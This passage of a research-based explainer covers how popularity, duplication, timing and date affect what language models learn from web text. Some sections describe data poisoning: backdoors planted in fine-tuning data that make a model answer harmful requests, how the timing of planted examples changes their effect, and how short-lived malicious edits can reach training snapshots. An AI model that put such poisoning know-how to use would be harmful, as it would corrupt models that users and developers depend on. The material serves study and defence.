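When a page is popular, other sites reprint it, quote a sentence or two, or repeat its claims in their own words. Deduplication removes most of the reprints but not the quotations or reworded versions, so if fifty local newspapers each write up a national newspaper's lighthouse article, the keeper's name may appear fifty more times in the training data. In this case, popularity affects what the model learns by increasing how often the name is repeated.

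Some developers have also used popularity directly. To build the training corpus for GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, based on users' votes for and against. When it trained GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI gave extra weight to an expanded version of this collection. Training went through that text about 2.9 times on average and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. At that time, OpenAI's models were therefore more likely to be trained on a statement if it appeared on a page that Reddit users liked.

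Votes now play a less direct part. The well-liked explanations that Li and colleagues used to train their classifier came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. They took the top-scoring answer to a question if it scored at least five and the question had at least three comments. The classifier then scores other pages by their words alone, so a page that reads like a popular explanation does well even if nobody has voted for it.

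Li and colleagues also trained the classifier on OpenWebText2, a public collection that follows GPT-2's approach of choosing pages by votes on links to them. The classifier then selected pages that resembled the ones people had shared. A model with 7 billion weights scored 34.7 when trained on these pages, compared with 41.0 when the classifier had learned from the forum explanations and answers to instructions.

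Giving extra weight to well-known sources has also become less useful as web filtering has improved. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the text in several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site. This raised the benchmark score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three less carefully filtered corpora, but lowered it by 1.2 points for their own best corpus. They tested all these sources together, so the result does not show the effect of Wikipedia alone. Developers may also want to include Wikipedia for benefits that a benchmark average does not capture, such as its coverage of obscure facts.

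A model can also train on Wikipedia's statements more often, even if developers give Wikipedia no extra weight, because other sites copy its articles and developers base questions and answers on its passages.

Some corpora use the number of copies of a text as a sign of its value. TxT360, which the research group LLM360 released in 2024, removes duplicates but records how many it found, so that developers can repeat heavily copied texts more often during training. The number of repetitions rises much more slowly than the number of copies. FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus from Hugging Face, also repeats some texts according to their duplicate counts, but it also considers how often its quality filters reject texts with similar counts, so more copies do not always mean more repetitions.

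This partly restores the repetition that deduplication takes away, although the restored copies are identical rather than reworded.

Many sites let visitors add text, so an established page can also contain statements its owner didn't write. Graf and colleagues studied how much of this text reaches a training corpus by passing saved copies of pages through steps like those used for Olmo 3. They estimated that text added by visitors could survive on roughly one in a thousand of the pages that Common Crawl collects, which is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the pool from which Olmo 3's training text came.

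The quality filters score a document as a whole, and replacing ordinary visitors' text with planted text made no significant difference to whether a page passed. Whether an added statement is kept therefore depends largely on the rest of the page. But text in automatically placed advertisements almost never reached the corpus, because crawlers such as Common Crawl's save a version of the page that doesn't contain it.

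### Whether each copy from a popular source has more effect

Models remember popular works better. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested how much text a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce from 32 books on Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. The model's assistant training had made it less likely to reproduce text, so they first trained it further on passages from other books. They then gave it 500 tokens from a book, compared its next 30 tokens with the original, and repeated this throughout the text.

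The more ratings a book had on Goodreads, a site for readers, the more similar the model's output tended to be to the original, with a correlation of 0.5. Similarity was highest for *The Communist Manifesto*, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Ma and colleagues think the likely reason is that popular books have more copies across the web.

They could not check this, because Meta has not published the training data. Some of the obscure books may have been missing from it. The number of ratings is also an imperfect guide to the number of copies. *The Time Machine* had more ratings than *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but the model reproduced *Alice* better.

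The Hubble experiment removes this difficulty by controlling the number of copies. Wei and colleagues took short passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books, judged by download counts. They inserted the passages different numbers of times, using the same range for both groups.

Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorize the popular books better, because the rest of the corpus was more likely to discuss them. They found no noticeable difference in the models with 1 billion weights. The models with 8 billion weights gave slightly higher probabilities to passages from popular books and reproduced slightly more of those passages. Wei and colleagues note that more sensitive tests might reveal a larger effect.

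These results suggest that popular books are easier to extract from ordinary models mainly because the models' training data contains more copies of them. But the results concern the popularity of a book, not of the page that carries it. Hubble's passages entered the corpus as bare text, with no indication of which site they came from. The comparison also tested only memory for exact passages. Discussion of a book elsewhere may help a model answer questions about the book more than it helps the model reproduce the text.

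It is fairly clear that a page's popularity has no direct effect on what a model learns from it, because the calculation that updates the weights doesn't use links or visitor numbers. If the newspaper and the hobbyist publish the same words about the lighthouse, popularity could affect how strongly the model learns them only through something else left in the text, such as the newspaper's name.

Developers can also add a document's source to its training text. Badoni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, in which models learned more efficiently when given information about each document's web address during training. Whether models learn to give more weight to some sources than others is a separate question, which matters most when texts disagree.

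### Search rank and the Pravda network

Burns reports preliminary figures from Brie Moreau, a marketing consultant who analysed more than 2 million citations in AI answers. When a chatbot looked for pages while composing an answer, a page ranked first on Google had a 46 to 48 percent chance of being cited, compared with about 37 percent for second place and 19 to 20 percent for tenth.

These figures concern live search rather than training. None of the crawling and selection experiments described above used search rank, so they don't test its effect on training. A simple correlation would not show that rank has an effect, because high-ranking pages also tend to have more links and more copies. Researchers would need to compare statements that have similar numbers of copies but appear on pages of different rank, then question a model about them with its search function switched off.

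The Pravda network shows how easily people confuse the two routes. Its websites, about 150 of them, republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages, producing millions of articles a year for very few readers. If only popular pages could influence chatbots, chatbots should rarely repeat the network's claims.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It asked them about 15 false claims the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated the claims. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing chatbots by flooding search results and web crawlers with its articles. Some of the answers linked to those articles, which suggests the chatbots found them by searching.

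Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this interpretation later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. When they questioned four chatbots, about 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. Most of the references were in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Their explanation is that there is little else to find on such subjects, so a search can put the network's pages first even though they are unpopular.

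The two audits used different questions and different sets of chatbots, so the gap between a third and 5 percent does not show that either is wrong. Neither audit shows how much the models learned from the network in training. The network's many articles could expose a model to its claims repeatedly, but deduplication would remove many of the reprints within each language, and nobody outside the companies knows how many articles passed their other filters. A better test would switch search off and put the same questions to two groups of otherwise similar models, one with training data that ended before the claims appeared and one with data that ended afterwards.

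## Whether it matters when in training the statement is seen

Popularity can change how many copies of a page enter a corpus, but not when the model reaches each copy. The order within a stage of training is usually random, so one page naming the keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse may come near the start and another near the end. The later page often has more effect on the final model, because what the model learns from a page fades as it trains on other text. But the learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, so a late page also changes the weights less, and in some experiments this second effect is larger.

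### The same texts in different parts of training

Wei and colleagues tested timing directly with six more Hubble models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the texts only in the first or second half of training for two of the models, and only in a single quarter for the other four.

The model given the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than the ordinary Hubble model, for which the copies were spread throughout training.

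Checkpoints from every 2,000 updates show that the first-quarter model learned the texts and then lost them. For Wikipedia passages with 256 copies, the log probability rose as the model saw more copies, peaked when it had seen them all, and then fell over the remaining 36,000 updates, or 75 billion tokens. This agrees with the estimate from the work of Chang and colleagues that a model of this size loses its whole gain after about 40 billion tokens.

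The comparison between the last-quarter model and the ordinary one isolates timing less well, because fitting 256 copies into a quarter of the run also put them closer together, about every 47 updates instead of every 188. This left less time for forgetting between copies. But the copies in the first quarter were just as close together, and the model still forgot them.

Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it. That should work for a dataset that developers can move as a block, but less well for a statement that is all over the web, since the model would keep seeing copies later in training.

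### Reading the training order from a finished model

Hubble's texts appeared up to 256 times. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether timing has an effect with ordinary text, using models whose developers had published the training order. The aim was to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. If a model gives slightly higher probabilities to texts it saw later, those probabilities will correlate with the training order, while an unrelated model's will not.

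The test uses Spearman's rank correlation. Take n training texts and number them in the order in which the model saw them. Then number them again by the log probability the model gives them, from lowest to highest. If d is the difference between a text's two numbers, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the training order and the order by log probability match exactly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that five texts, in training order, have the log probability ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences between these ranks and the texts' positions in training add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8.

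In real models the correlations were far smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, the model would give the later of two randomly chosen training texts the higher log probability only about 50.3 percent of the time. Most of the variation in log probability comes from differences between the texts, because a software licence is easier to predict than a poem no matter when in training the model sees them.

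Such a small effect can still be decisive, because chance correlations shrink as the number of texts grows. If the developer shuffled the data and the model under test is unrelated, ρ typically strays from zero by about 1/√n. The exact test converts ρ into

t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up how often chance would produce a value at least that high. For a correlation of 0.01, the results are:

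| Texts | Typical chance correlation | t | Probability of 0.01 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million sequences of 64 tokens. They also subtracted the log probability that an independent model gave each sequence, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard texts. With this correction, they needed a tenth as many texts.

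The test worked on Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and on several generations of OLMo. It also exposed a labelling error in one widely used Pythia model, which is documented as trained on deduplicated data but has the trace left by the training order of the corpus that was not deduplicated. The trace also survived in most of the roughly 40 models that other people had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo.

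More surprisingly, the correlation with training order survived further pretraining. OLMo-7B still showed a correlation with the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens, and a later version did after another 2.3 trillion. The second pass used a new order, so it cannot have produced a correlation with the old one. This favours the power law over the straight line as a description of forgetting, because in most estimates for a 7B model the straight line reaches zero well before 2.3 trillion tokens.

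The remaining effect is tiny, though, and hardly shows in what a model writes. Kuditipudi and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B continue short passages, then counted how many runs of eight tokens in its output also occurred in each training batch. With text sampled after 100,000 updates, they needed more than a million tokens of output to reliably detect extra overlap with recent batches. After 43,000 more updates, they could not detect the order of those first 100,000 batches even with 19 million tokens.

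### Why order hardly affects what a model can recite

An earlier study of the same family of models, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), concluded that order makes little difference. The researchers had expected models to memorize later texts better. They gave the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Then they counted the successes in each batch of 512 sequences.

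If successes occur at the same average rate λ throughout training, independently of one another, the number k in a batch follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts fitted this distribution extremely well. Biderman and colleagues concluded that memorized sequences are no more common near the end of training than near the beginning, and that developers cannot keep a model from memorizing a text by changing when the text appears in training.

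Both findings can hold, partly because this method would miss a small trend. Suppose the average rose steadily from 9.5 memorized sequences per batch at the start of training to 10.5 at the end. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 also has a variance of 10, and the trend would raise the variance to only about 10.08, so the fit would still look excellent. The comparison also ignores the order of the batches, which a rank correlation uses.

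The two studies also used different tests, and exact reproduction is much less sensitive than log probability. Many of the sequences that a model can reproduce are common phrases and standard passages with copies throughout the corpus, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the words. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It followed memorized sequences through the training of Pythia-1B and found that the model learned many of them early. The samples of code often contained boilerplate.

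Hubble did find a large effect of timing, using random passages and biographies. It controlled every copy of these texts, so a text placed early in training did not appear again later. In the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, a text that the model could recite probably kept reappearing throughout training.

Evidence is also mixed on when in training models absorb text most readily. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study models while they train, lists this as an open problem. In work it cites from 2024, models absorbed text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, even though they had more unused capacity earlier. The paper suggests that models at that earlier stage may not yet grasp language well enough to store a passage. In other work it cites, memorization jumped at the end of training, and models gradually forgot earlier text unless they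 saw it again.

Souly and colleagues found no such difference when they held the learning rate fixed. They took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 updates and trained each on batches containing only examples of the language-switching backdoor. All three learned it within about four batches. Training on so many planted examples at once may hide differences that would matter for a single page.

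Changing a lot of late text in a consistent way can affect a model much more than the position of one passage does. Biderman and colleagues went back to checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the last 7 percent with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On a test of which occupations a model associates with men and women, models of every size then gave fewer stereotyped answers, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Late text can overturn a pattern learned over hundreds of billions of tokens, at least when there is this much of it. The researchers did not make the same change early in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depended on the change coming late.

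### What a model's activations reveal about order

Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of training order in the probabilities a model assigns to its training texts. Order also shows up when a model answers a new question about something it has learned. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied this in *Fresh in Memory* by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

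The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when and where each was born, and replaced every name with a random string so that the model could not use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on one group after another, going through each group's questions and answers five times. They then asked about the people in a form the model had not seen in fine-tuning and averaged its activations for each group.

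The six averages, projected onto a suitable plane, lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The gaps between recent groups were wider than those between old ones. Four separate fine-tuning runs, with different strings in place of the names, gave nearly parallel lines.

The averages could line up even if individual people could not be matched to their groups. So Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell people in the first group from people in the last. The probes were right more than 90 percent of the time on people they had not been trained on. They were less accurate at telling neighbouring groups apart, especially old ones. With extra training, the model could also name the group a person came from, with about 80 percent accuracy on people left out of that training.

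Two follow-up experiments help to show what the line represents:

- When the researchers trained the model on one of the groups again, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end. The line therefore doesn't record when the model first met a person. Groups that had originally come after the repeated one sometimes moved with it and changed places.
- When they instead trained on all six groups mixed together, 30 times over, the probes still told the first group from the last about 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. By then the model had seen every group equally recently, so the line can't represent the time since the last exposure alone.

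Training on one group 15 times instead of five also pushed it further towards the recent end. A model could therefore confuse a fact it has seen often with one it has seen recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model's confidence and how well it predicted the answers did not fully explain the signal.

These results don't show that the model prefers recent claims. The groups contained different people, so no fact in one contradicted a fact in another. The probes detected the order in which the model learned the groups, but a model may not use that information when choosing an answer. Training was also split into distinct stages, whereas in pretraining, mentions of a well-known person are scattered through the whole run.

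### When a later exposure has less effect

To measure the effect of a falling learning rate, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests. They put the planted examples at random points in training, all at the beginning, or all at the end.

Placing at least 100 of the examples at the end of training worked very well at a constant learning rate. When the rate fell steadily during training, late placement hardly worked, because the rate was very low by the time the model reached the examples. Scattering them still worked as well as it did at a constant rate. In a dataset of 10,000, 100 planted examples and the 100 harmful requests without a trigger that accompanied them made up the last 2 percent. If the rate falls to zero in a straight line, it averages only 1 percent of its starting value over that stretch.

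Souly and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on early placement. In the text, they report that 20 planted examples were enough at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, a result they call surprising and cannot explain. In the captions of two figures, they describe early placement as mostly ineffective. Both might be true if early examples left a partial backdoor that more examples did little to strengthen, but they don't suggest this. Their separate finding that 100,000 clean examples remove the backdoor almost completely is a better guide to whether the effect of early examples lasts through a long training run.

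*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) shows the same reversal with a cleaner comparison. Researchers planted secret codes in the fine-tuning data of four models that process both images and text, then measured how strongly each model favoured the planted code over alternatives. Codes that came late in training scored higher than early ones when the learning rate was constant, but lower when it fell. This held for every model in all three repetitions. The drop under the falling rate remained when the researchers tested each code after the same delay, so it reflects weaker learning rather than a difference in time to forget. The two schedules also differed in their total amount of learning, so the exact mechanism remains open.

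Hubble looks like an exception. Its learning rate also fell, averaging about 15 percent of the peak in the last quarter, but the model still learned the late texts best. One difference is that the rate never went below a tenth of the peak. Another is that the late texts were spread over a quarter of the run instead of a few final updates.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a way to weigh the two effects. They measure a finished model's loss on every training batch, in the original order. The resulting curve would be flat if the model retained all batches equally well, and it dips where the model has retained more.

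Part of the shape follows from the learning rate and weight decay. Update i contributes to the final weights in proportion to its learning rate, ηᵢ, and to the fraction that survives weight decay:

cᵢ = ηᵢλ (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where λ is again the strength of the decay and T the number of updates. The first factor favours updates made at a high rate, and the rest favour late ones. If the rate falls from η to zero in a straight line, the contribution is largest when the fraction of training still to come is √τ, with

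τ = 1/(ηλT)

For example, τ = 0.1 puts the peak about 32 percent before the end.

But this isn't the whole story, because a contribution can survive in the weights and stop being useful. As training moves the other weights, a change that once improved the prediction of a passage may no longer do so. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a factor for the fraction of training completed, t, and predict the curve as

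1 − c(t)ᵖ × tᵐ

after rescaling, with p and m fitted to data. The factor tᵐ discounts early updates.

With Hubble's settings, the formula for cᵢ alone implies that an average update from the first quarter of the run should contribute about 2.5 times as much to the final weights as one from the last quarter. But the finished model remembered only the late texts. Weight decay can't explain that, so the likely cause is that later training on other text had made the early changes useless.

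A low learning rate may also help a model retain repeated text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared schedules in which the rate began to fall at different points. The earlier the rate began to fall, the fewer times a dataset could be repeated before the model got worse at predicting new text. The model tolerated the most repetition when the rate stayed constant. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model fitting repeated examples more closely at a low rate, when other updates add less noise. If so, one late exposure has little effect, but a few hundred can add up to a large one, as they did in Hubble.

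### Selected data at the end of training

Developers often save high-quality, recent or specialised data for the last part of training, when the learning rate is falling, because they expect later text to count for more. Olmo 3's midtraining is one example. If the falling rate reduces how much a model learns from late text, this practice may waste some of the best data.

Bergsma and colleagues tested when in training such text helps most. They trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in computer code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and measured how well the models predicted code. For every schedule, the model that predicted code best was the one that saw the code-rich text where the retention curve was lowest.

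With one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training, and the code helped most just before the drop. The final stretch misleadingly looks like the best time to teach the model something, because its loss on new text falls quickly after the drop. When the learning rate fell to zero in a straight line, the curve's low point came slightly before the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues also argue that the curve explains why Meta's Llama 3 405B did no better on a set of school maths problems after its final phase included practice problems from the same source.

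The differences between early and late batches shrank when models trained on more text per parameter. Developers now train many models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, so a batch's timing may matter less in those models than in these experiments.

Work from 2026 suggests that the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data matter in combination. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10 percent of training. One lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. The other, called warmup-stable-decay, kept it constant for most of the run and lowered it only in the last 10 percent. Adding curated data gave the best score of the four combinations under warmup-stable-decay, but slightly lowered the score under the cosine schedule. The report suggests that the model needs time to adjust to new data, and that the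 learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for it to adjust.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found a similar pattern in 19 sets of experiments. The best results came from introducing the selected data while the learning rate was still high and lowering the rate some time later. In two settings with a standard model, the best schedules lowered the rate over the last 40 percent of the selected data in one and the last 20 percent in the other. Starting to lower the rate as soon as the selected data arrived, or never lowering it, gave worse results.

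The same paper analyses a simplified learner that minimises a bowl-shaped loss through noisy updates. If the learning rate is constant, it is best to put all the selected data last. If the rate falls linearly and steeply enough, that order can stop being the best. Under some further assumptions, the best order for a long enough run is ordinary data, then a mixture, then selected data.

Another approach keeps the learning rate constant and averages the weights of several late checkpoints. Averaging smooths out the noise that a falling rate would remove, while the last texts still produce full-sized updates. *Puro-2B* (2026), a small model trained on a tight budget, used this method with data arranged from lower to higher quality, averaging six checkpoints from a continuation at a constant rate.

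*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) proposes that the learning rate at the end of training explains much of the disagreement about whether order matters. It describes an experiment with 1.5 billion weights and 30 billion tokens in which ordering the data helped more when the learning rate was constant than when it fell in the usual way. If so, a reported effect of order is hard to interpret without the learning-rate schedule. Model size may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic features. The orders differed less in training stability as the models grew, but the study did not test what the models remembered of particular texts.

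Nearly all of this work measures general performance or loss on whole batches, so it shows only indirectly what happens to one sentence about a lighthouse. How much timing can matter for such a sentence depends largely on the number of copies. If N copies are placed at random in a training run, an average of 1/(N + 1) of the run remains after the last one. That average is half the run for one copy, where the random order of the data makes a big difference, and about 2 percent for 50 copies.

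Even 2 percent of a run as long as Olmo 3's is about 116 billion tokens, slightly more than the 105 billion after which, by one estimate, a 7B model loses its gain entirely. If developers select a page for midtraining, the model sees it much closer to the end of training, in the last 100 billion tokens before the long-document stage, whether or not it also saw the page much earlier.

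## Whether newer text is learned more strongly than older text

Developers usually shuffle pages from many years together, so when a text was written normally doesn't affect when it appears in training. Newer text therefore doesn't normally get any advantage that comes from appearing late in training.

The two exceptions are when developers save a fresher crawl for a late stage of training and when they keep updating a finished model as new text appears. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested the first on a model with 6 billion weights that had trained on crawls up to 2021. Using text from 2024 instead of 2021 for the last 30,000 updates raised its general benchmark score from 71.7 to 73.2 percent. They attribute the gain to the quality of the 2024 crawl, and the benchmarks did not test knowledge of recent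 events.

Dates can still matter in a shuffled corpus, through the number of texts that make a statement and through dates written in the texts.

### How old versions of a fact build up

People keep writing about an event for years, and crawlers collect the older pages repeatedly, so recent information has had less time to build up in the training data. This matters most when a fact changes, because the data also contains everything people wrote about the old version.

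Suppose a museum opened at the Skellan Point lighthouse at the start of 2015. Ann Pell was its director until the end of 2023, when Tom Reyes took over. Each year, twenty new pages name the current director. A developer uses every crawl from 2015 to the end of 2024, ten a year, and each crawl has a 5 percent chance of catching any page that is online. If the pages appear evenly through the year and never change, the expected counts are:

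| | Naming Pell | Naming Reyes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages written | 180 | 20 | 9 to 1 |
| Pages caught by at least one crawl | 157 | 5 | 33 to 1 |
| Copies caught in all crawls together | 500 | 5.5 | 91 to 1 |

The second row applies if the developer removes duplicates across all crawls, and the third if it removes them only within each crawl. Either way, Pell's name appears far more often in the training data, although Reyes has been director for a year. The real gap could be smaller, since a new appointment often brings a burst of coverage and some old pages disappear.

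Deduplication can also determine which version of a page stays in the training data. If the museum edits its staff page and changes only the director's name, the old and new pages are near-copies. The Olmo 3 team kept the copy with the latest crawl date, which would be the page naming Reyes, while a pipeline that kept the earliest copy would keep the page naming Pell. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a corpus from 114 monthly crawls and removed near-copies only within each month, which would keep both versions. They did this partly because comparing across months might delete updated pages in which only a few key facts had changed.

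### Cutoffs that differ from the stated ones

Developers often publish a model's cutoff date, the date of its newest training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' knowledge extends that far. They collected versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each month's versions. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

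RedPajama, a family of open models from 2023, had an effective cutoff in the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that more than 80 percent of its copies of Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most had come from web crawls. Deduplication had missed many of them, sometimes because two copies differed only in spacing or citation numbering. Another model, trained on a corpus that excluded Wikipedia's own site, still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

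Results from the Pythia models help show that the number of copies is the cause. The March 2020 version of Wikipedia was deliberately repeated three times in their training corpus, and the models predicted that month's versions best. In the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus, the effective cutoff was earlier and less distinct.

News articles, which seldom exist in many dated versions, did not show this lag. Models whose crawls ended in early 2020 predicted New York Times articles less well if they were published after about that time, so the models' effective and stated cutoffs agreed. The lag seems to affect mainly texts and facts that have older versions.

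Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predict whole articles. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, instead asked models, without mentioning a year, about 9,000 facts that had changed at least four times since 2000. Meta's Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts from 2019.

The model had nevertheless learned many of the newer answers. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 against the facts of 2022 on F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions it already had some chance of answering correctly. This raised its score on the test questions to 27.9. The fine-tuning did not supply the answers to the test questions, so it must mostly have changed which of its stored answers the model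 gave.

Preference explains only part of this, though. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards different years, it did best with 2019. They suggest that the training data contained too little text about the most recent facts, but they could not check this because Meta has not published the data.

Later models show the same lag. Fabre and colleagues built a test from about 7,000 facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Every question named a year, and the wrong options included answers that were right in other years. Open models such as Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 did worse on more recent years and were often close to chance for 2024. Larger models in the same family scored higher for every year but declined in the same way. The decline began before the models' cutoffs, so it was not limited to years missing from their data, such as 2024 for Llama 3.1, whose data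 ended in December 2023.

### The age of a whole corpus

The date of a corpus also affects performance on tasks that don't ask for particular facts. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four models with 1.5 billion weights each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, then tested it on examples from different years.

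Models did best when the pretraining text and the test came from about the same time. Each year of mismatch in pretraining hurt performance roughly a seventh as much as a year of mismatch in fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove the pretraining effect. Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the corpus than when it was older. Even so, the 2022 model did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama era. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also reports a steeper loss on tests newer than the corpus, using more recent corpora.

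A newer corpus therefore makes a model better with newer language and subjects and somewhat worse with older ones. This shift doesn't show that the model learns more from each new text, because a newer corpus also contains more new texts.

### Training in date order

Researchers can separate the date of a text from its frequency by training models on the same texts in different orders. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, did this with invented biographies, each repeated 1,000 times with dates from 2000 to 2024. Some details never changed, while employers changed about ten times. They trained one small model on all the records in random order, with the year written on half of them. The model was right about 98 percent of the time when a question named a year, but it gave the latest answer only 25 percent of the time when no year was named.

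Zhao and Zhu then trained this model a little further on records it had already seen, with each person's recent records in date order. It then gave the latest answer 93 percent of the time and did as well as before on questions that named a year. With the same records in random order instead, it gave the latest answer 22 percent of the time.

Both versions were trained on the same records the same number of times, so the difference must come from the order. The model favored the newest fact because that fact came last in training. Reversing the order would presumably have made it favor the oldest.

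Fabre and colleagues found a similar effect with real web text. They trained two models on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. The two did about equally well on general benchmarks. On the questions about changing facts, which had four options each, the shuffled model did best for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024. The date-ordered model answered 38.6 percent of the questions correctly for 2024, compared with 32.4 percent for 2020.

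The comparison isn't exact, because the model trained in date order was also trained on crawls from 2025, which contain a further year of writing about 2024. But Fabre and colleagues saved a version of the model after each year's text, and each version did best on the year just before its data ended, so the extra year of crawls is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model favoured older facts because successive crawls repeat them, though they did not count the repetitions.

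Training in date order also makes a model forget. When Fabre and colleagues mixed text from 2020 into the last 30,000 updates, the model recovered a little of its older knowledge but did worse on 2021 to 2025. In the TiC-LM experiments, models trained on one monthly crawl after another lost much of their ability to predict the older crawls. Li, Armandpour and colleagues largely prevented this by mixing a fixed share of older text into each month's data and adjusting the learning rate. The resulting models nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. But the older text made predictions worse for fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch, a programming library.

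Other researchers leave out later text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. These models are useful for testing forecasts, because the test is fair only if the model's training text doesn't cover the event being predicted. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), ChronoGPT models failed to name the winner of any US presidential election after their cutoffs.

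Researchers could also use such a series to test directly how old versions build up. They could take a fact that changed in 2010, for example, and see how many more years of text a model needs before it prefers the new version.

### When the snapshot is taken

Crawls and copies of Wikipedia are snapshots that record each page at one moment, so a false sentence that editors remove within hours will usually not appear in any of them. If a snapshot does include it, the sentence can enter every corpus that developers build from that snapshot, even years after the correction.

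If the timing of an edit is unrelated to the timing of the snapshots, the chance that a snapshot includes it is roughly the time the edit stays online divided by the time between snapshots. An edit that lasts one day has about a 1 in 30 chance of being in a monthly snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, warns that short-lived bad edits are more likely to be included if people can predict when a site will be copied. It proposes copying pages in a random order, or holding back new text until trusted moderators have had time to reverse bad edits.

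Even if the false sentence gets into one snapshot, the model may not learn it, since the snapshots before and after would have the correct version. In Hubble's larger corpus, a single copy left almost no detectable trace, though a sentence in Wikipedia may well be copied or reworded elsewhere.

### Whether a written date helps

If a page gives the year in which Reyes became director, a model could in principle learn that his name is the newer answer. Whether it learns to use the year depends partly on the order of training. Zhao and Zhu measure how much the year helps in predicting a fact as

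R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

Here I is the person and the kind of fact (such as an employer), V is the answer, Y is the year, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If half of a person's records name one employer and half name another, the uncertainty without the year is 1 bit. If the year determines which employer is right, no uncertainty remains, so R is 1.

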